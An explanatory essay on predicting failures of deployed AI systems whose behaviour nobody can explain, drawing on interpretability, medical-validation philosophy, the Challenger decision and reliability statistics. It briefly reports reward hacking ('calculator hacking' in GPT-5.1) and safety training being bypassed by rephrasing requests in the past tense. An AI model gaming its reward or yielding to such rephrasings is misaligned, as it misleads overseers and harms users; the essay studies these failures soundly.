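# Predicting failure in deployed AI systems whose behaviour is poorly understood

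## What it means to deploy a system nobody can explain

A deployed AI system is a trained model in real use, together with the instructions, tools, data and users around it. Most of the systems the public uses are built on language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies use these systems to answer customers, write software and summarise documents, often with good results. But not even the people who made such a system can explain in any detail why it gives one answer and not another.

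The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) estimates that almost a billion people now use general-purpose AI in their work and daily lives. According to the report, its failures are hard to foresee because researchers cannot reliably explain why a system produces a particular output, and tests before release cannot anticipate every way in which it will fail. An organisation may have good reasons to deploy such a system anyway, but it then has to predict failures from whatever other evidence it can get.

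### From text to product

Making a language-model product takes several stages, often at more than one company. Developers first gather text, much of it from the internet, and remove harmful material and duplicates. They then use this text to train a neural network, a large set of simple computing units joined by connections whose numerical strengths are called weights. The network predicts the next word of a passage, and a training algorithm compares the prediction with the actual word and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After weeks or months of training on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the developers have a base model, which can continue almost any text but is not specialised for a particular task.

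Developers train the model further by showing it examples of the behaviour they want. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer is scored, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score, called the reward signal, can come from people who judge the answers or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. Developers alternate between training and testing until the results satisfy them.

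A deployed AI system includes more than a model. Bengio and colleagues distinguish GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with web access, content processing and a chat window. A hypothetical company that wants a support assistant but has no model of its own might rent one from a large developer. The company writes the instructions that the model receives before every conversation, including the refund policy, connects the model to its order database, and adds a filter for abusive language. After releasing the assistant, it reads the complaints and makes changes. The developer may also replace the underlying model, so an assistant that passed its tests in June can be a different system by December.

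### Every step known, the answer unexplained

The company can document everything it did, and the developer can do the same at greater length, but neither record would explain why the system gave a particular answer. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) explains why. The code that defines and trains an image-recognising network can run to fewer than 100 lines, and students learn to understand it. Training then fills the network with millions of weights. Anyone with access can inspect each weight and repeat every calculation, which amounts to a complete description of the network. Yet Lillicrap and Kording know of nobody who can say how the network tells a cat from a dog, other than by pointing at the weights.

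Their explanation depends on how far a skill can be reduced to rules. Noughts and crosses allows 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found such a list for Go, and any short list would leave out a great deal that still improves play. Image recognition looks more like Go. Networks that sort the photographs of ImageNet, a standard test from 2012, are hard to shrink below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people cannot read even the shrunken versions. The training code is short because almost all of the skill comes from the data, which reflect a world full of particulars that follow from no principle (balloons are rubber or foil, and children and clowns tend to be holding them). Similarly, no programmer gave the support assistant a rule that "I've changed my mind" can mean "cancel my order"; that knowledge is somewhere in the weights, mixed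 up with everything else.

Lillicrap and Kording were writing about networks far smaller than today's, and they leave open whether someone will eventually find a readable description. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, gives much the same account of modern language models. A food-delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer added that feature, but nobody knows precisely why a model summarising a financial document picks certain words, or why it occasionally makes a mistake after many accurate summaries. Developers choose the architecture, the kind of data and the training algorithm, but they don't design the exact mechanism that training produces. Amodei has a reason to stress this problem, since he is arguing for more research on it, but Bengio and colleagues, who have no such programme to promote, also conclude that researchers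 often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a harmless case. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, and did so more with each generation. No test score collapsed and no training measurement jumped, so nothing pointed to a particular change. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1, and that ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions. A reward signal for that personality had favoured creature metaphors, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit beyond that personality. Although OpenAI had designed the reward itself, it had to investigate its own product to learn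 what the reward had done.

### How it was built, what it has done, why it does it

In the goblin episode, OpenAI knew how it had built its models, including the reward for the Nerdy personality. It could find out what the models had done by counting goblins in their answers, but it did not know why they mentioned goblins until it investigated. A cause in training explains the habit in general, but knowing it does not let anyone predict which replies will mention a goblin.

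Knowing how a system was built, knowing what it has done and knowing why it behaves as it does are not equally useful for prediction. Someone who knows how a developer built a system knows what training pushed it towards, and can change that training. Lillicrap and Kording think this is the best understanding of neural networks that anyone has for now. But training that encourages one behaviour can also encourage another, as the Nerdy reward did. A record of what the system has done shows how often it behaved in particular ways. Those frequencies hold for conditions like the recorded ones, but may not hold under new instructions or with a new sort of customer. Knowing why the system behaves as it does would be the most useful, since a person who understood the mechanism could in principle work out its behaviour in situations that no record covers.

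*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) warns against confusing an explanation of a failure with a prediction of it. If a delivery robot fails to deliver a parcel, the paper argues, the key question is whether anyone could have anticipated the failure, which a good explanation afterwards does not settle. The paper treats prediction as a separate problem for a second model, which uses facts about the situation (the weather, the route, the user's request) to estimate whether the first model will succeed, without needing a theory of how the first model works.

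### Failures, ordinary and ruinous

A failure is behaviour that goes against the system's stated purpose or harms someone, whether or not anyone notices. A customer may believe a wrong answer if it is written confidently. The definition includes harm because an assistant can do what its company intended and still hurt the person it is talking to. A failure mode is a recognisable kind of failure, such as inventing a refund policy. The failure rate is the share of uses in which a given failure mode occurs. Calculating it requires defining a single use, and for a support assistant the obvious choice is a conversation.

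Evidence about failures comes mostly from evaluation and monitoring. An evaluation tests the system's behaviour under conditions the tester chooses. Monitoring means collecting and judging evidence about the system while it is in use. Either can contribute to validation, which is evidence that the system performs well enough for a stated use, whether or not anyone can explain how it does so.

Both activities rely on proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for the real goal. The company wants its customers to leave with their problems solved, but it cannot observe that directly, so it counts the conversations that end without a call to the staff. An assistant that makes generous false promises would score rather well on that measure. Reward signals are also proxies, and a proxy tends to become a worse measure of its goal once somebody optimises it, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

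The assistant handles 1 million conversations a year. Its ordinary failure is to make a customer a wrong promise, such as a refund that the policy rules out, and this happens once in 10,000 conversations. It may also have a ruinous failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, such as giving a stranger access to every customer's records. These figures are assumed for the example. A real company would know neither failure rate on the day of release, and would be much more likely to learn the first one later than the second.

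*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes a similar gap in severity as common among AI agents, which are systems that use tools and act with little supervision. Most of their failures are benign, but some are catastrophic. A single rate for "failures of any kind" would reflect the wrong promises almost entirely, so the company could watch it improve for years while the ruinous failure remained just as likely.

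### Four questions about the next failure

"Will it fail?" is too vague to answer. The company could mean any of the following:

1. Will a failure mode that it already knows about occur at all?
2. How often will it occur?
3. In which cases will it occur?
4. Will a kind of failure appear that nobody has listed?

Showing that a system can fail in some way reveals little about how often it will. A tester might spend a day arguing with an assistant and finally talk it into promising a forbidden refund, but few customers argue for a day. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, criticises pre-release tests across the industry on these grounds. Developers choose test prompts because they are difficult, severe or hostile, which makes them good for finding rare dangers but a poor guide to how often failures occur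 in ordinary use.

An accurate success rate can be useless to someone deciding about a single case. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes six hypothetical self-driving systems, each with an average score of 62.5 percent over roads that vary in windingness and fog. Success can be forecast quite well from windingness alone for one system, from fog alone for another, and from both together for two more. For the remaining two, any pattern is complicated, if there is one. A passenger who knows only the average cannot tell whether to set out tonight. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) makes the same point with a high jumper. Knowing that she reliably clears two metres and fails above that is far more useful than knowing that she has cleared 85 percent of her attempts. When a system's failures are predictable in this way, people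 can plan around them.

Suppose the company manages this and finds that the assistant makes wrong promises only when a customer asks about returning a gift. It can then send those conversations to a person. If it leaves them to the assistant, it still does not know next year's failure rate, because that depends on how many people return gifts, which is not a fact about the model. The finding also does not help it predict other kinds of failure.

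Those other kinds are the hardest to reason about, since testers work from lists and a list can omit things that look obvious afterwards. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who got past a model's safety training simply by rephrasing harmful requests in the past tense. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, turn the worry into a quantity. Their method requires two judgements about every output: does it contain a failure, and if so, is this a kind of failure that no earlier output has shown? After *t* tests, the quantity of interest is

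*R*ₜ = P(output *t* + 1 contains a failure of a kind not yet seen, given everything observed up to test *t*).

Statisticians call this the missing mass. The classic example is a naturalist who wants to know how likely the next animal is to belong to a new species. Failure modes lack even the rough boundaries that species have. A false promise of free delivery, for example, could be a new kind of failure or another case of the refund problem. Li and colleagues let the developer decide, within limits, such as the rule that a failure that already counts as familiar cannot become new because the list has grown. The most useful of their definitions for a company seems to be that a failure is new if the fixes already in place would not have dealt with it.

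Discovering a new kind of misbehaviour does not show how often it will occur. Williams and colleagues report that an audit of simulated conversations would have exposed "calculator hacking" in GPT-5.1 before its release. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns a training score without doing what its designers meant to reward. Once the behaviour was on their list, they could forecast its frequency in a later model, GPT-5.4, but the forecast was about 21 times too low. After each release, they check whether the list missed an important kind of misbehaviour, whether each known kind became more or less common as predicted, and how close the predicted rates were, but these checks do not cover predicting which conversations will go wrong.

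A small *R*ₜ also doesn't mean that little is at stake, because it weights each unseen kind of failure by its probability and not by the damage it would do. An *R*ₜ that most developers would call negligible could still include the assistant's ruinous failure, at a rate of once in 10 million conversations.

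## Why organisations can succeed without an explanation

The company behind the support assistant cannot explain the assistant's answers, and on the day of release it knows neither of the assistant's failure rates. The company may still be right to release it. People have long relied on things they could not explain. The best-documented examples are in medicine, which is why much of the argument about unexplained AI comes from philosophers who write about doctors.

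### London's argument from medicine

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued against the view that doctors should refuse AI systems whose reasoning nobody can follow. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. What justifies using a system is evidence that it does a task better than the available alternatives.
2. A trial can supply that evidence even if nobody knows how the system works.
3. In medicine, knowledge of how things work is too patchy to decide what doctors should use.
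4. A general demand for explanation would therefore make doctors give up some accurate systems for worse ones, and patients would suffer.

The first premise concerns what an organisation would use instead of an opaque AI system. To diagnose its patients, a hospital would usually ask a doctor, and London points out that a doctor's judgement is rather opaque too. Doctors constantly adjust for a patient's age or other illnesses in ways that no trial has checked, and equally qualified doctors may disagree about the same facts. A hospital can at least run an AI system on thousands of cases with known answers and count the mistakes.

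London supports the second premise with the history of drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism. They have used lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century, and it is still uncertain why it works. The strongest evidence for a treatment comes from a randomised controlled trial, in which chance decides who receives it. The treated and untreated groups then differ on average only in the treatment, so if one group does better, the cause is either the treatment or luck. Luck is an unlikely cause in a large trial, so the trial can show that a treatment works even if nobody knows how.

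Theories of mechanism have a poor record in medicine. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would keep the cancer from returning, until trials showed otherwise. Researchers stopped one trial of large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A early because the people taking them, who were at high risk of lung cancer, were getting cancer and dying more often than the control group. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval. London contrasts this with structural engineering, where engineers know the causes well enough to calculate whether a bridge will stand. It therefore makes sense to ask a bridge designer for an explanation.

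London wants hospitals to use a system only for the specific tasks on which someone has tested it. The tests should use data from varied settings, a trial should then compare patient outcomes under the system with those under current care, and audits should continue after release. The company could do something similar by sending a random half of its customers to human staff and comparing the results. Without such a comparison, the company can say only that its product seems to work, which doesn't meet London's standard.

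### The asthma finding

Critics of opaque models often cite a study by Rich Caruana and colleagues, who trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. A neural network was more accurate than the alternatives, but it predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma than for the general population. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment lowered their death rate. A hospital that used the scores to decide who needed intensive care might have withheld that treatment from them. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model that they could read, because they could find and correct its weight on asthma.

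London replies that the low scores were correct estimates of the risk of death under usual care. The mistake would be to use them as estimates of how likely patients were to die without treatment. Nobody can learn that from these records, for asthmatics or for anyone else, because every patient's outcome reflects the care they received. A readable model trained on the same records has the same limitation, and its readers may mistake its associations for causes. London recommends working out which decision the data can support, testing the system on that decision, and using it for nothing else.

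London seems right about where the error lies, but he understates how hard it is to catch by testing. The usual test compares the model's predictions with records held back for the purpose. The network would have passed, since the asthmatic patients in those records had also received intensive care. A trial in which hospitals acted on the scores would have exposed the problem, but it would have harmed asthmatic patients. A doctor reading the model could have spotted the problem with little effort. So even if London is right that justified use doesn't require an explanation, one can be worth having because it may reveal that a test doesn't measure what the system will be used to decide. But the explanation helps only a reader who already knows that asthma is dangerous, and medical knowledge has many gaps.

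### Whether validation is enough

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, defines the two sides. On the Validation View, a clinician is justified in using an opaque AI device's output if the device has met the safety and reliability standards that apply to medical drugs and devices. On the Explanation View, she is justified only if she is offered an after-the-fact explanation that enables her to understand why the system produced the output. The two views conflict when a device has met those standards but comes without such an explanation.

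Holm defends the Explanation View for decisions that doctor and patient should make together. In an example he takes from Bjerring and Busch, an opaque system ranks the treatments for a patient with breast cancer, puts the removal of both breasts first, and lists the side effects. The doctor can tell the patient that the system is very accurate, but not why it predicts a better outcome from this operation than from the alternatives. The patient therefore cannot weigh the reasons for the operation against what matters to her. Holm does not extend the objection to all of medicine and accepts that validated accuracy may sometimes be enough.

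Current explanation methods may not give the patient what she needs. For medical images, a common method colours the regions that most influenced the output. Holm acknowledges that the colours don't show which features of a region mattered, and that doctors tend to assume they were the ones they would have looked for themselves. He suggests that the coloured image can come with a text naming the features that mattered. Critics also object that after-the-fact explanations misrepresent how the model reached its output. Holm replies that people learn from simplified scientific models such as the ideal gas law, even though these also get details wrong. Grote (2023) argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that patients would be better served if doctors gave them general information about how the model works.

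Holm's objection concerns what a doctor owes a patient, and it would apply even to a system that never made a mistake, so it gives no reason to expect an unexplained system to fail more often. London could accept it without changing his view of the evidence. The objection still matters to the company, because a customer whose refund the assistant has refused can fairly ask why, and the assistant's overall accuracy does not explain the decision in her case.

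### Reliable processes and readable models

The Validation View needs an account of why a good record justifies trust in the next answer. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek 2018) offers one for computer simulations, which run through too many steps for a person to check. It starts from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's example, if a reliable espresso machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's is likely to be good too, but a lucky cup from a bad machine gives no reason to expect another. Under Durán and Formanek's version, which they call computational reliabilism, a researcher is justified in believing a result if a reliable simulation produced it.

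One good cup does not show which sort of machine made it. Goldman's theory does not require the believer to know that the process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek think that scientists must have reasons for relying on their methods. They list four sources of such reasons:

- **Verification and validation.** Researchers check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements.
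- **Robustness analysis.** They check whether differently built models agree. Two simulations of an epidemic in Italy agreed closely on its timing, although one had 5 to 10 percent more of the population falling ill.
- **A history of successes and failures.** Techniques that have worked before lend some support to the models that people build with them.
- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists judge the assumptions and the plausible range of results. Durán and Formanek consider this a rather weak source by itself, since experts can be idiosyncratic.

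These sources apply only partly to language models. Verification compares a program with the equations it should solve, but no equations define good customer service. Agreement between two language models is weak evidence if both learned from much the same text. Language models also have a short history of use, and developers keep replacing them. An organisation therefore has to rely mainly on validation against observed results. Grote also criticises a later version of the theory, which Durán and Jongsma wrote for medicine. Under that version, a model is reliable if it is more likely to be correct than an unreliable one, so a slight improvement on a bad model would qualify. An organisation can use the four sources to decide where to look for evidence, but not to decide how much is enough.

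In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that organisations making high-stakes decisions should build models that people can read, such as a short decision tree, instead of deploying an opaque model and adding explanations later. Grote traces her position to the claims that added explanations often misrepresent the model and that opaque models are not necessarily more accurate. She has proposed that nobody should be allowed to use an opaque model for a decision that deeply affects lives without first proving that no readable model has similar accuracy. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), organisations would then probably use opaque models for such decisions rarely, if ever.

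Rudin and London disagree less than it seems. London objects to giving up accuracy for readability, but his argument gives no reason to prefer an opaque model when a readable one is just as accurate. Their disagreement therefore depends on whether readability reduces accuracy, which can differ from task to task. Grote observes that basically all the recent breakthroughs in medical AI come from deep learning, which is opaque. For open-ended conversation, nobody has a readable model that comes close to a language model. But the company does not need a language model for everything the assistant does. A refund policy is a short list of rules, and ordinary code can check the order date and decide. The language model would then only handle the conversation, though it might still misreport the decision.

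### Intellectual debt

The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain says people take on "intellectual debt" when they use an answer first and explain it later, if ever. His example is the leaflet for the wakefulness drug modafinil, which states that its mechanism is unknown. He compares this with technical debt, the hidden problems that build up when programmers make quick fixes to an old system. Zittrain doesn't think people should avoid all such debt, and he says only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked. But he worries about how much of it society is taking on and who is keeping track.

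He worries partly about unusual inputs. Students at MIT changed the pixels of a cat photograph so slightly that it looked the same to a person, yet Google's image recogniser classified it as guacamole with complete confidence. Interactions between systems can also cause failures. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon were using automatic pricing for the same book about flies. One set its price at 99.83 percent of its rival's, and the rival set its own at 127.059 percent of the first seller's. Each rule makes sense alone, but together they multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.27059, or about 1.27, each day. At that rate a $50 book passes $1.7 million in 44 days, and the lower of the two prices did reach $1.7 million. Neither rule involved machine learning, and both were easy to read, so understanding each part of a system does not guarantee that its overall behaviour will be predictable. Prediction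 is harder when the parts are opaque, because their combined effect can't be calculated from known rules. Testing the combinations also soon becomes impractical, because 10 systems form 45 pairs and 100 systems form 4,950.

London's argument is consistent with all this, because he defends using a system for tasks on which someone has tested it, and that doesn't cover a doctored photograph or an untested combination of systems. But Zittrain's examples show how few situations the testing can cover. They also show a use for theory that London's argument leaves out. People with a theory of why something works may notice when the theory stops fitting and so learn early that conditions have changed, whereas people without one may not know which changes matter.

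The limit is tighter for AI than for drugs. A pharmacist dispenses the same molecule that the researchers tested, and bodies in one city resemble bodies in another. Grote argues that results from trials of AI models transfer less well, since a model's performance can drop even at another hospital in the same city. He cites a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during training but could not grade many of the images from a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting. A trial of the support assistant would also go out of date whenever the developer replaced the underlying model.

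Zittrain also fears that research will shift towards producing answers and away from understanding them. This concern is harder to fit into London's framework, which considers one use at a time. Each hospital or company may be right to use a system it cannot explain, even if science as a whole comes to rely too much on unexplained answers.

### Where unexplained systems do well

An organisation that cannot reason from a mechanism has to learn from experience. Experience teaches more in some kinds of work than in others.

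Stable inputs help, because last year's failure rate predicts next year's only if conditions are similar. The organisation also needs quick and visible feedback. It can notice a crash immediately, but a customer who is falsely promised a refund may not complain until she tries to claim it weeks later. If she gives up without claiming it, the organisation never counts the failure.

Errors should be small and reversible, because an organisation has to suffer some of them to learn from them. The company might need to see 50 wrong promises to estimate a failure rate with any precision. At $5,000 each, including staff time and lost business, these would cost $250,000, which the company can afford. It cannot use this method to learn about a failure that would force it to close.

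Finally, checking the work should cost less than doing it. Suppose that a person can do a task at cost *w*, the system attempts it at cost *a*, and checking the attempt costs *k*. With probability *p* the attempt is wrong and the person does the task after all. The expected cost with the system is *a* + *k* + *pw*, so the system saves money only if

*a* + *k* < (1 − *p*)*w*.

In an invented example, a programmer would charge $60 to write a piece of code. The system writes it for $1, and checking it costs $10. The check finds every error, and the programmer writes the code instead in the 30 percent of cases where the system gets it wrong, which adds $18 on average. The expected cost is $29, about half of what the programmer charges. If checking means reading every line at a cost of $45, the expected cost is $64 and the system is not worth using.

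Programming often meets these conditions, since tests run in seconds and a team can usually undo a bad change. The support assistant meets only some of them. Most of its conversations are routine, and the company can make up for a wrong promise. But feedback is slow, and having staff check every reply would cost nearly as much as having them write it. Exposing every customer's records would be ruinous and irreversible, and it is too rare for the company to learn from earlier cases.

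### A profitable product with an expected loss

Suppose that each conversation earns the company $2 before the cost of failures. The ordinary failure happens once in 10,000 conversations and costs $5,000, or $0.50 per conversation. That leaves $1.50 per conversation, so the accounts show a profit of $1.5 million a year over 1 million conversations.

The ruinous failure happens once in 10 million conversations and costs $50 million, or $5 per conversation. The true expected result is therefore

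$2 − $0.50 − $5 = −$3.50 per conversation,

an expected loss of $3.5 million a year. The accounts will seldom show it. The chance of getting through a year without the ruinous failure is (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 90 percent. The chance of five such years in a row is about 61 percent, and the company would have earned $7.5 million by then. One ruinous failure would wipe out 33 years of profit.

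The product breaks even only if the ruinous failure happens less than once in 33 million conversations. The company has 1 million conversations a year, so it will be a long time before its own records can show whether the failure is that rare.

The company may also not bear the whole loss. If it owns only $10 million, that is the most it can lose in the ruinous failure, which makes its expected loss $1 per conversation. Its own expected result is then a gain of $0.50 per conversation, while customers and creditors bear the other $40 million of the loss. An owner who understood this and cared only about money would keep the assistant running, even though the company's success would be a bad bargain for everyone else.

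### How success breeds tolerance

In practice, there may be warning signs before the ruinous failure. The assistant might show one customer another customer's address, for example. Someone reports it, an engineer adds a line to its instructions, and nothing else goes wrong that year. The team will naturally conclude that the fix worked. But the company already had a 90 percent chance of avoiding the ruinous failure that year, so even a useless fix would look successful nine times out of ten.

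The joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets were closed by rubber seals called O-rings, which were damaged on flights before the loss of Challenger and its crew on 28 January 1986. *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study of the ‘Normalization of Deviance’* (Hond, 2025) recounts how engineers added a heat-resistant putty as a further sealant. The shuttle kept returning, and NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. Before Challenger's last launch, engineers warned that the weather was too cold for the seals, but they did not have enough data to persuade the managers.

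The official inquiry into the 1986 loss of the shuttle Challenger pointed to managers who broke rules to launch on time. The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the launch decision that year and concluded that the cause was mistake, not misconduct. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, first published in 1996, she calls the process that led to it the normalisation of deviance. The later edition (Vaughan, 2015) also describes a similar decision process behind the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003.

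In Vaughan's account, the same cycle repeated for years. A sign of danger appeared, NASA formally acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Each time, reviewers compared the seals with what the previous review had accepted instead of the original standard. By 1986 the engineers were accepting behaviour that a conservative reviewer in 1977 would have rejected, though nobody had decided to lower the standard that far. Vaughan stresses that they were not gambling, since they had analysed the damage and the flights that followed seemed to prove them right.

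NASA's engineers had drawings of the joint and could calculate the stresses on it. A company that can't explain its assistant's behaviour has much less evidence to weigh against past successes, so those successes are likely to influence its decisions even more. The company could protect itself by listing, before release, the warning signs that would make it stop, and comparing each new incident with that original list. Anyone who wanted to lower the standard would then have to do so openly, though the company still wouldn't know how likely a ruinous failure is.

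### What companies report

Surveys give some idea of how many organisations think AI pays. The consulting firm McKinsey questioned 1,719 people in 97 countries between May and June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function. Of the organisations using AI, 44 percent were scaling it across the enterprise, up from 38 percent a year earlier. Among people who used AI in their own work, 80 percent said it had made them more productive. Only 37 percent credited it with any contribution to their organisation's profit before interest and tax. That share was 39 percent the year before (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025), so wider use has not yet led a larger share to report a contribution to profit.

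Some of the survey's results fit the conditions above. Almost a third of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build the same thing with AI coding tools, and code is relatively easy to check. Respondents most often reported savings in supply chains, service operations (which would include a support assistant) and manufacturing. The survey did not test whether easy checking or quick feedback explained these results.

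About 6 percent of respondents were what McKinsey calls high performers, meaning they attributed at least 5 percent of profit to AI and described its value as significant. Nearly three-quarters of them said their organisation had fundamentally redesigned its workflows around AI, compared with a quarter of the others. This does not establish that redesigning workflows produces profit, because there were only 92 high performers and successful companies may have more money to spend on reorganising. High performers were also twice as likely to have a defined process for measuring AI's impact, and companies that measure an effect are more likely to report one.

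All these figures are individuals' reports about their employers, weighted by each country's share of the world economy, and nobody checked them against company accounts. Respondents' expectations have been inaccurate before. In 2025, 32 percent expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14 percent said that it had. The survey also does not separate systems that people can explain from systems that they cannot, so it does not directly test London's argument.

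Asking companies about last year's profit would also miss a danger like the assistant's. If 100 companies each ran an identical product, about 90 could truthfully report in any given year that AI had raised their profits, even though all 100 had an expected loss.

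## What a record without failures proves about rare ones

Suppose the support assistant has handled thousands of conversations and nobody has found a wrong promise. The company can rule out high failure rates, because an assistant that failed often would probably have failed by now, but it cannot conclude that wrong promises never happen. The more conversations the company has checked, the lower the failure rate it can claim.

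### The rule of three

Let *p* be the failure rate, and assume that every conversation has the same chance of going wrong, whatever happened in the others. One conversation goes well with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* in a row go well with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out satisfies

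(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* log(1 − *p*) = log 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, log(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The company needs 30,000 clean conversations to rule out wrong promises at a rate above 1 in 10,000, and the assistant handles that many in about 11 days. Ruling out the ruinous failure at a rate above 1 in 10 million takes 30 million clean conversations, or 30 years of use. Showing that this failure is rarer than the break-even rate of 1 in 33 million would take a century.

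A good assistant can also fail the test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, ten times better than the company wants to show, it still has a 26 percent chance of making at least one wrong promise in 30,000 conversations. With one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the company needs about 47,000 conversations to make the same claim. The company also has to notice the failures. If customers report only one wrong promise in ten, 30,000 conversations without a complaint rule out only rates above 1 in 1,000.

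### How far a clean year predicts the next

The 95 percent in this rule describes how surprising the record would be if the rate were higher. It is not the probability that the rate is low. To get a probability, the company has to start with a belief about *p*, called a prior, and update it on the record. The simplest prior treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *n* clean conversations, each rate gets a weight proportional to (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the chance that it would have produced that record. The probability that the next *m* conversations are also clean is then

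∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)^(*n* + *m*) d*p* ÷ ∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1).

If *m* equals *n*, this is barely more than one half. So after one year without failures, the company should put the chance of another at only about one half, and the chance of ten more in a row at about 1 in 11.

That prior is too pessimistic for most products, since it implies an average failure rate of 50 percent before any testing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derive the same even odds for software that runs continuously, concede that the prior is unrealistic, and ask how much a better one would help. In their example, a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and the requirement is an even chance of lasting a million hours. For one observer, the test raises the program's chance of lasting that long from 46 percent to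 the required 50, so nearly all of the observer's confidence predated the test.

The same problem applies to the assistant's ruinous failure. The company has a 90 percent chance of a clean year, which would rise only to 99 percent if the failure were ten times rarer. Because a clean year is likely either way, it hardly helps the company tell whether the product makes or loses money.

### Why more testing did not solve the problem for aircraft

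Littlewood and Strigini wrote about software for aircraft, trains and power stations. The most quoted requirement for airliners was less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. They note that even this requirement implies about a 10 percent chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An engineer without strong prior beliefs would need to see a billion hours of operation without failure to have even odds of a billion more.

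Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in the same year, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Seeing a single failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

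Engineers have not been able to avoid such waits by fixing faults as they find them and projecting the improvement forward, because frequent faults show up first. Later faults take longer to find, and fixing them achieves less. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analyse, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total time on test rose almost twelvefold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and they see no way to gain confidence that it has not except to run the program for a long time again.

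Another hope was redundancy, in which three teams write separate versions of a program and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, at least two fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli report an experiment by Knight and Leveson that tested whether failures are independent, using 27 versions of a program and a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everyone.

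A company that has a second language model check the first one's replies is also assuming that their errors are independent. If each model is wrong once in 10,000 conversations and the errors are independent, both will be wrong once in 100 million. But an oddly worded question may well confuse both. The company can find out how often that happens only by observing joint errors, and if they are rare, it needs as much testing as it would to show that a single model fails that rarely.

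AI developers have one advantage over aircraft engineers, because they can run thousands of test conversations at once. Butler and Finelli calculate that testing becomes feasible for a program that rarely receives inputs in use but can process them quickly in a test. They add that someone must still decide whether each output is correct. At one minute per conversation, reading 30 million of them would take 500,000 hours, or about 280 years of full-time work. An automatic grader is much faster, but it will misjudge some conversations.

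Littlewood and Strigini advise designing systems so that nobody needs such a reliable program. They cite British nuclear guidance that barred designers from assuming that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so separate safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the protection. The company could likewise use ordinary code to restrict the assistant to the logged-in customer's records. The assistant could then expose everyone's records only if that code failed too, and the code is short enough for people to inspect.

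### Three assumptions that AI products break

The rule of three assumes that conversations are independent, that future ones resemble past ones, and that the system stays the same. None of these assumptions holds well for the assistant.

Failures tend to come in clusters. One customer may find a wording that gets a forbidden refund and post it online, where hundreds of others copy it. Test results can cluster too, if testers write the conversations by rewording a smaller set of originals. Suppose 30,000 clean test conversations are variations on 300 originals, and all the variations on an original succeed or fail together. The company then has only 300 independent results, and the upper bound on its failure rate is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000.

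The inputs also change. A failure-free record from the summer includes few of the gift returns that arrive in January, and this kind of distribution shift can make the bound irrelevant. Littlewood and Strigini call it a truism that the same operating system is much more reliable at some sites than at others.

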